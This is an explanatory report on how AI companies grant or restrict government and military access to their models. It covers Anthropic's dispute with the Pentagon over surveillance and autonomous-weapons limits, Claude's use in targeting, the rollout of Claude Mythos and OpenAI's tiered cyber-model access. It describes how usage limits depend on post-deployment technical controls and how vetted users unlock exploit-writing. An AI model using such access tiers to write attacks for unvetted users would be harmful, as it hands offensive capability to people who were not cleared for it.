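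The only recorded case of Anthropic asking about a particular operation shows how little it could see of the military's use of Claude. According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object. The district court saw no threat in this, but the appeals court saw a dispute about what the contract allowed, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

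Michael said Anthropic wanted the military to call for permission in real time. Even that would have relied on the military's honesty, because Anthropic would not have known when a call was needed.

This is awkward for Anthropic, which argues in court that it is harmless because it cannot interfere with the Pentagon's use of Claude, but tells the public that its limits protect against dangerous uses of AI. Both statements can be true, but the protection then depends on whether the Pentagon keeps its word and what Anthropic can do if the Pentagon breaks it.

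### Whose contract, and what remedy?

Tillipman argues that contracts are a poor way to govern military AI, partly because the remedies depend on the type of contract and who signed it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rules for federal purchases, gives contractors a set procedure for disputes. Anthropic's July 2025 prototype agreement is not covered by those rules or by the law that governs ordinary contract disputes. Anthropic could therefore object, suspend work or withdraw only to the extent that it had negotiated those rights into the agreement.

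Claude reached the military's classified networks through partners such as Palantir, not through that agreement. When Anthropic announced the award, it said Claude was already part of the work on those networks. Tillipman calls such partners integrators, because they build another firm's model into a larger system and sell that system to the government. The integrator has its own commercial agreement with the AI developer, which may determine how the military can use the model.

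The court's order supports this, describing the January 2026 terms as ones the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to. A military analyst who broke the terms might never have signed or even seen them, and Anthropic might have had to raise the breach with the partner first. A company like Palantir has good reason to avoid a dispute with one of its most important customers.

Even if Anthropic discovered a breach and had a clear right to complain, Tillipman expects a remedy to arrive months or years after the use in question. Under the standard rules, the remedy would usually be money, which makes little sense when the government misuses a model for surveillance, because the company may not have lost any. The people under surveillance have suffered the harm, and they are not parties to the contract. They may be able to sue the government under the Constitution or surveillance law, but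 they could do that without Anthropic's usage policy.

Anthropic's strongest threat would be to end the contract, but this would withdraw Claude from every user, including those who had kept to the terms, and could not undo past misuse. It might not even stop further misuse, because Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model. The copy on the military's systems would presumably keep working until the Pentagon or a contractor removed it. The government might also refuse to stop using Claude. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until there was a replacement.

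The administration's behaviour in February 2026 makes that report believable. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a danger to national security, but also that it would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic had offered several times to help with an orderly handover, so nobody had to test whether the government could have forced it. Hegseth nonetheless treated continued supply as the government's decision.

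In March, Tillipman suggested that the government preferred OpenAI's terms partly because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling its system during an operation. Evidence that came out later in the lawsuit shows that Anthropic could not disable the models it had already delivered. It could have enforced its limits only through lawyers. This strengthens Tillipman's broader argument that a contract limit is only as good as the technical controls a supplier keeps after deployment.

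The limits still had some value. Government departments employ many lawyers to keep them within their contracts, and an official who knowingly broke a written ban on spying on Americans would risk a scandal. The best evidence is the Pentagon's own objection, in Michael's memo, that Anthropic's terms restricted military operations more than the law did and amounted to an "operational veto". The Pentagon would have had little reason to fight so hard to remove the terms if it had felt free to ignore them.

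### Claude in the Iran war

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The military kept using Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, citing several news reports, describes Claude as the main AI tool of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven system and helped with intelligence assessments, battle simulations and target identification. According to the *Washington Post* report cited by Tillipman, it was generating proposed targets. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed on 12 March that his company was still using Claude.

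Abiri presents this as the military using Claude despite a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. That is a little unfair to the Pentagon, since Trump's order gave it six months to phase Claude out. But the need for such a long transition supports Abiri's point that the military depended on Claude, which it was using in a war while the government was about to exclude the supplier as a security risk.

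Whatever Anthropic's public policy says about targeting, the relevant limit at the Pentagon was the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic's complaint describes as warfare without human oversight. A system that suggests a target for an officer to approve does not clearly violate that ban, and whether it does depends largely on how closely the officer checks the suggestion. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. An officer who approves a long list quickly, without time to check the evidence for each target, may be providing little oversight. Anthropic had no way to tell how closely officers were checking.

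One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such cases and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

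Amodei's answer is what one would expect from the head of a company that cannot see the military's prompts, though it may sound evasive. Unless the Pentagon or Palantir releases the records, outsiders cannot establish whether Claude had anything to do with the school. Even if Claude proposed the target based on old information and an officer approved it, the military may have kept to both of Anthropic's limits.

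## Which governments have been given access, and on what grounds?

Most governments with access to a restricted AI model can do much less with it than the Pentagon can with Claude. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release, to judge how dangerous it was. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a model from the same family by September, after Anthropic offered it a place in a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. The US military uses Claude in actual operations, as *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) confirms.

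News reports tend to use "access" for testing a model, defending networks with it, and using it in operations. Testers learn what the model could do in an enemy's hands. Defenders can repair the network they are protecting, but they also end up with a list of flaws that would be useful for attacking anyone who has not yet fixed them. Operational access lets a state use the model against other people. The boundaries between these kinds of access depend partly on trust, because testers could keep their findings and use them later.

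### Countries that get nothing

AI companies do not sell to some countries at all. By September 2025, Anthropic did not offer its commercial services to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, for what Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) described as legal and security reasons. ChatGPT was also unavailable in China.

A Chinese company could get around such a list by opening a subsidiary abroad, until Anthropic closed that gap in September 2025 with a rule based on ownership. Anthropic argued that foreign subsidiaries could obtain its technology and advance military applications, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). The rule also covers companies majority-controlled from Russia, Iran or North Korea, and The Decoder called it the first such policy from a major US AI company.

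An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the cost of blocking sales to Chinese firms would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) noted. By February 2026 Amodei was putting the cost at "several hundred million dollars", and he described the excluded customers as firms "linked to the Chinese Communist Party".

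The rule is less selective than that description suggests. Majority ownership is enough for Anthropic to turn a customer away, even if it finds no link to the party. A company with a 40 per cent Chinese stake and close ties to the Chinese army would pass the ownership test, though Anthropic might catch it some other way. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon had designated some of the excluded firms as Chinese military companies. Anthropic could have barred only firms with that designation. That would have matched its stated worry about military use more closely, but firms could have evaded it more easily through new subsidiaries.

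The rule is written for companies, but it also limits what governments can buy. Chinese and Iranian government agencies cannot become customers, and neither can state-owned firms that either government sets up abroad. Any other government can buy only the ordinary product unless it negotiates an exception.

Anthropic grants exceptions to the United States because, in Amodei's words, AI should help "defend the United States and other democracies". He did not name any other democracy whose armed forces use Claude.

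### Meta's list of allies

Meta has published the names. After opening its Llama models to US defence agencies in November 2024, it extended national security use to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which together with the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, described the new group as "key US democratic allies". (This is Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, and not Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.)

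The permission covers national security in general, not just testing or defence. Kaplan wrote that Llama had helped US agencies with decision-making and "mission-specific capabilities", though his one detailed example was an army pilot project to speed up routine repairs. He also argued that Llama suits secret work because a government can download it, train it further on classified data and run it on devices in the field, none of which Meta would see.

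Being a democracy and a US ally was evidently not enough to get on Meta's list. Poland, Spain and the Netherlands meet both conditions, but Meta left them off, even though NATO's own institutions can use Llama. Meta may add them later. Kaplan called the approach "step-by-step" and said Meta would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government". He did not explain why Italy came before Poland, or what Poland would have to do to be added.

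### OpenAI and the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the United Arab Emirates, the first under "OpenAI for Countries", a scheme to help governments build their own AI capacity. The agreement provided for a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI's partners in the project included the Emirati company G42 and the US chip maker Nvidia. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the country would also be the first to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and would use OpenAI's tools in government, energy, health care, education and transport. OpenAI hoped to reach ten such partnerships in the scheme's first phase.

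None of this is a government exception, and OpenAI did not announce that the Emirati armed forces could use its models for targeting or hacking. But a large computing cluster is a more lasting asset for a state than a subscription, and OpenAI described the scheme's aim as "sovereign AI capability".

OpenAI described the scheme as "rooted in democratic values", and the network it hoped to build as "democratically powered". The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties. One could argue that the values are supposed to be in the technology and the terms of supply, so the customer need not share them. The other reasons in the announcement fit the UAE much better. OpenAI had worked out the agreement "in close coordination with the U.S. government", thanked President Trump for his support, and called the scheme a way of helping allies. The UAE would also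 invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States, beyond an earlier promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the country.

OpenAI conceded in its July 2026 principles that some important allies may not pass a democracy test. By then, it had been working with one such ally for more than a year.

### Who got Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted-access programme for a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that Anthropic would not release the model generally until it had better safeguards. In the meantime, defenders could use it to repair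 their software before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic named eleven partners, all American. The largest were Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google and Apple. The others were the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

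Anthropic may have had reasons other than nationality for choosing a mainly American list. These companies make much of the software that European governments use, so a repair to Windows protects a ministry in Berlin as well as one in Washington. JPMorganChase is harder to explain this way, since a large European bank could have made much the same case for itself. Anthropic also gave a geopolitical reason, warning that such capabilities could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies" and arguing that the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. It had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

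No government was among the named partners. In the week after the launch, *Politico* asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* summarised the answers. Only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks. It had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to run any tests. ENISA would not comment. *Politico* found no agency that had the model, though eight is a small sample and some may have preferred not to talk.

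Britain had access to Mythos Preview. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an assessment of the model on the Monday after the launch. The institute judged it a significant leap over earlier models but could not be sure it would succeed against well-defended systems. The British government said it had already acted on the findings.

Anthropic did not publish its reasons for treating Britain differently. The Decoder attributed the difference to expertise. The British institute had £100 million in public money and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The EU's nearest equivalent, the AI Office, had more than 125 staff, so its size was not the problem, but it had struggled to recruit and had left key posts unfilled. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*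 (Schaefer, 2026), Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, similarly suggested that Anthropic may have wanted the best outside testers with the least risk of leaks and bureaucracy, and that the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity".

The British institute's record is a plausible reason for Britain's access, but Britain is also one of the closest intelligence partners of the United States, and public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. A German agency with the same record would have been a good test case, but no such agency existed.

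### OpenAI's offer to the EU

By 11 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. The same day, OpenAI said it planned to offer the Commission's AI Office GPT-5.5 and a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*). It also promised the cyber model to European businesses and governments, with security briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI for Countries, told Schaefer that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

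OpenAI was offering less capability than Anthropic was withholding, although it looked generous. GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that the cyber version was not meant to be much more capable than the public one, only more permissive. Mythos Preview was unreleased, and Anthropic believed releasing it would be dangerous.

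OpenAI's programme shows how a company can give different users different levels of access to the same basic model. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a harmless scanner instead. For a vetted defender, the model writes the attack but will not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for approved specialists who test systems with permission, will run it.

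To get these higher levels of access, users must prove their identity, show that their work is defensive and authorised, and secure their accounts against phishing. OpenAI did not list nationality among the conditions. In its April action plan for cybersecurity, however, OpenAI presented the work as a response to the threats facing "the United States and its allies".

OpenAI said that since early May it had worked with EU and national cyber agencies to equip them with its most advanced cyber models.

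### ENISA's wait for Mythos

Anthropic may not have been free to do the same. Schaefer reported in May that the US government opposed, on security grounds, any expansion of access to Mythos, but did not name an official who had said so. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that if this was true, Europe could not claim strategic autonomy while the US government decided which models Europeans could see.

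The Commission tried pressure as well as talks. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. The Commission's legal power to do this was doubtful. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* argued that the EU's AI Act had no mechanism for compelling an American company to share a model. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the act, told *Politico* that Anthropic would have binding obligations if it put Mythos on the European market, which it had not done. EU guidelines do treat some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market, so the Commission could argue that Anthropic had these obligations anyway, though that would be a difficult case to make.

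On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Commission officials had flown to San Francisco the week before to press their case. An ENISA spokesperson was more cautious: "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed." The Next Web guessed that the open questions included how much of what it found ENISA could share with member states. That would matter because ENISA advises and coordinates national agencies and has little critical software of its own to scan.

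The next day Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements and maintain software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria are sensible and do not depend on nationality, but Anthropic named neither the organisations nor the countries, so outsiders cannot check how it applied them. It also said the expansion followed several weeks of close work with partners including the US government, which had presumably dropped any objection by then.

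ENISA still had to wait for access. In June, US export controls suspended all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for nearly three weeks. On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson said that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). OpenAI had already given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber, and had also given it access to the newer GPT-6 Astra.

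ENISA therefore waited about five months from the launch of Glasswing, and more than three from Anthropic's offer. Anthropic made the offer two months before the Commission's new powers took effect, so those powers cannot explain it, though they might have helped to settle the conditions. Neither side has said whether ENISA may only test the model or may also use it to search European systems for flaws, which would be far more valuable to member states.

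In October Anthropic moved its Glasswing members into the top tier of a wider verification programme, which security teams can apply to join. For a company with a security team, applying is better than waiting for an invitation. It is less clear how the programme helps a government that wants to know whether it is eligible.

### What Washington heard about cryptography

A company can give a government a dangerous capability by telling it what a model has found, without handing over the model. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies.

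In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards.

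These weaknesses are unrelated to a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that Anthropic had published five days earlier, though many people confused the two. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or revealed whether the discoveries break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

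Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. When asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he said those were questions "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A British agency had tested Mythos itself in April, but in December Britain depended on what the United States chose to share. The companies did not mention telling any other government.

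There are good reasons to keep the methods from the public. Security researchers normally report a flaw to the people who can fix it before they tell anyone else, and Anthropic and OpenAI argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But neither reason explains why the US government should be the first to know, or how the French and Japanese governments should be treated.

The explanation is probably partly practical, since both companies are American and a US agency writes encryption standards that much of the world uses. But the NSA's job is to break other countries' codes as well as to protect American ones. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, an intelligence agency that understands it may have an advantage over every country that has not yet changed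 its encryption. There is no evidence that the NSA has used the findings this way. However, the companies did not announce any limits on what the government may do with the findings, although they do announce such limits when they supply a model.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Companies can also take access away. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Amnesty International identified the unit as Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He did not name the unit.

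Smith cited the terms of service. "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians," he wrote, and he said Microsoft had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades. The evidence he described in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* was indirect. Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so it examined its own accounts, internal documents and messages rather than the ministry's files. It found support for parts of the newspaper's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

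Microsoft restricted how the ministry could use its services but kept it as a customer. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, confirmed that the company still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation, and helped protect Israel from cyberattacks. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the rules. The law firm Covington & Burling completed the investigation without changing the findings. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the data itself.

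According to the same report, in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft went beyond its standard commercial agreements to give the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing hostages. It approved some requests and refused others, but did not say what it had refused. Microsoft said that it had tried to protect the privacy of civilians in Gaza while providing this help.

Microsoft ran the service itself and could stop it, whereas Anthropic cannot switch off a model on the Pentagon's classified network. But Microsoft was no better at noticing the problem, and Smith thanked *The Guardian* for reporting based partly on sources with information that Microsoft could not get. Stopping the service may not have stopped the surveillance, because the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, according to press reports that Microsoft cited.

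In this case, Microsoft's rule protected Palestinians from the government of a US ally, whereas Anthropic's limit on Pentagon surveillance protects Americans. One case is not enough to tell whether Microsoft would have acted without the newspaper story, or whether it would treat every government the same way.

### Published criteria and inferred ones

The companies define whom they exclude much more precisely than whom they admit. A firm can check whether it is excluded because Chinese shareholders own more than half of it, for example, but the Polish defence ministry cannot tell from Meta's announcement how to join the list of approved governments.

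| Decision | Published ground | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Majority control from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; risk of military use | Whether close ties without majority ownership also count |
| Meta's allied access to Llama | "Democratic US allies" | Why some democratic allies are missing |
| OpenAI's UAE agreement | Help for allies, coordination with Washington, shared investment | How much democracy counted |
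| OpenAI's cyber models | Identity, authorised defensive work, account security | Which governments would fail the vetting |
| Project Glasswing | Security requirements, damage from a successful attack | Which countries, and why ENISA waited |
| British tests of Mythos | None from Anthropic | Probably expertise, perhaps also alliance |
| Cryptography disclosure | Time for defenders to act | Why the US government heard first |
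| Microsoft's withdrawal | Ban on mass surveillance of civilians | How much evidence is enough |

No single criterion explains all of these choices. Democracy does not explain why the UAE was given access, or why Britain could test Mythos when Germany could not. Alliance with the United States fits the countries that received access, but France and Germany are old allies and did not get Mythos in April. Expertise is a good explanation for the British institute's access but does little to explain Meta's list.

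Contact with the US government comes up most often. Meta promised to consult it about adding countries, OpenAI coordinated the UAE agreement with it, Anthropic worked with it before expanding Glasswing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI consulted it about the cryptography. These statements may exaggerate its influence, since American companies with government contracts have a reason to advertise good relations with Washington, and a company that consults the government may not follow its advice. Even so, a foreign ministry estimating its chances of getting a restricted American model would probably learn more from its standing with the US government than from the companies' published criteria.

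## What happened when the Pentagon refused Anthropic's limits?

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could have bought from another company, but in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In August a federal judge in California found most of these actions unlawful. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the one designation that only it could review.

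### The negotiations

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions.

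Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei argued mostly on engineering grounds. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he told Michael that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in military operations.

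Anthropic also objected on principle. It held that dropping the limits would erode "the very purpose for which our company was founded", and in January Amodei called in an essay for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Better models might one day resolve the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance, since a more capable model is better at monitoring people. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to think that no test result would settle the dispute.

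On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's bargaining position a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Until then, a company could negotiate its own list of forbidden uses, as Anthropic had. Michael now had less room to compromise, because any concession to Anthropic would be an exception to Hegseth's order. The General Services Administration drafted a clause that would extend the rule to contracts with civilian agencies. If it takes effect, an AI company will not be able to avoid the rule by giving up military work.

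By this time the two sides were also arguing in public. Newspapers cited unnamed sources about the talks and quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei discussed the issue with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Both he and Michael complained in their emails about the "noise".

### A deadline and two social media posts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The account of the meeting in the court record comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

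He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea of compelling Anthropic.

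Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that, taken literally, would have stopped even a caterer at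 an army base from using Claude.

Agencies began to comply within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. The agency that looks after US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo that Michael completed on Monday 2 March. That day he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

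### How well the Pentagon's reasons fit the record

The Pentagon's best argument was that Congress and the President should decide what the armed forces may do, because voters can replace them but not Amodei. If one supplier could add its own limits, all the others could too, and a commander would have to learn each company's rules before an operation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

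That is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another. Both limits had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, and during that time the government gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified workloads. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no record of the Pentagon identifying any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March.

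Michael's memo went further and claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He was referring to the alleged demand for real-time phone calls, which he dated to a meeting on 4 December. Lin treated it as an offer to relax the limits in particular cases, which fits the record better than Michael's description. Still, an officer could reasonably dislike the offer, because calling Anthropic during a missile attack would be a poor way to find out whether a defensive system was allowed to act on its own. But without the offer there would have been no exceptions, so the officer's real objection would be to the limit.

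The Pentagon also relied on the question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds details from the appeals court's opinion. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the incident "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. A military that hears such a question second-hand has good reason to ask the supplier what it meant, and Amodei's answer was reassuring. Michael went on negotiating for two months after the operation, so he probably did not see the incident as an emergency.

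Michael also worried that Claude was unpredictable. He warned that it might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But a deployed model does not change, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The general worry about unpredictability is still fair, though it also applies to the models the Pentagon would buy to replace Claude, and it impressed the appeals judges. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

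That left trust as the only thing that set Anthropic apart. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because the company was using the talks for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court, the government also cited a leaked memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February. In it, he called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. Such a memo might well make a customer stop trusting a supplier, but it cannot have been one of Hegseth's reasons for the designation, because the government's own index dates the published leak to 4 March, the day after he signed it.

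The government's later behaviour also makes its distrust harder to believe. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before the public launch in April. By mid-April, according to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying the model and the White House budget office was preparing rules so that other agencies could use it. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. It would be odd for an intelligence agency to install a model from a company suspected of sabotage, and the government gave Lin no explanation. The government could, however, distrust a company's model in a weapons system and still accept its help in finding software flaws.

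The Pentagon's strongest argument is the one about authority, and it supports ending the contract. Little evidence supports the Pentagon's reasons for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. The agreement includes the clause he wanted, and its limits mostly refer to existing law and Pentagon policy. The published text adds no limit on autonomous weapons where those rules do not require human control.

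The clause banning domestic surveillance that OpenAI added in March begins "consistent with applicable laws". This could mean that the ban prohibits more than the law does, or that it covers only what the law already forbids. OpenAI can point to the rest of the amendment to support the broader reading, because that text mentions tracking people with commercially acquired personal data, an area where US law is permissive.

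The word "intentionally" creates a bigger gap because, as Tillipman pointed out, it leaves incidental results open to argument. Amodei had warned Michael about those results, so the OpenAI clause arguably permits what worried Anthropic.

OpenAI relies more on engineering. It provides its models only through the cloud, with its own safeguards active and its security-cleared staff involved. The Pentagon therefore cannot install them on a drone that must work without a connection, though a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a weapon connected to it. OpenAI might also detect a suspicious series of requests through its monitoring, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

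It is less clear what OpenAI could do about such requests. Pentagon lawyers interpret the limits first, and if they considered the work lawful, the department would argue that the contract allows it. OpenAI's safeguards could still block a request, which would lead to much the same dispute that Anthropic had with the department. The published extracts from the contract do not show how the parties would resolve it.

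The agreement also casts doubt on Michael's stated fear that Anthropic would interfere with its model during an operation. A company that runs safeguards on a live cloud service is better placed to interfere than one that hands over a finished model. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI's arrangement, presumably because OpenAI had agreed that the government would decide which uses were allowed. This supports the view that the dispute was about authority and had little to do with sabotage.

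Google and xAI also accepted terms allowing any lawful use of their models. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. But Anthropic's refusal at most kept Claude from being used for the purposes it prohibited, because the Pentagon could now pursue them with advanced models from several other companies that didn't impose Anthropic's two limits.

### Why two courts reached different results

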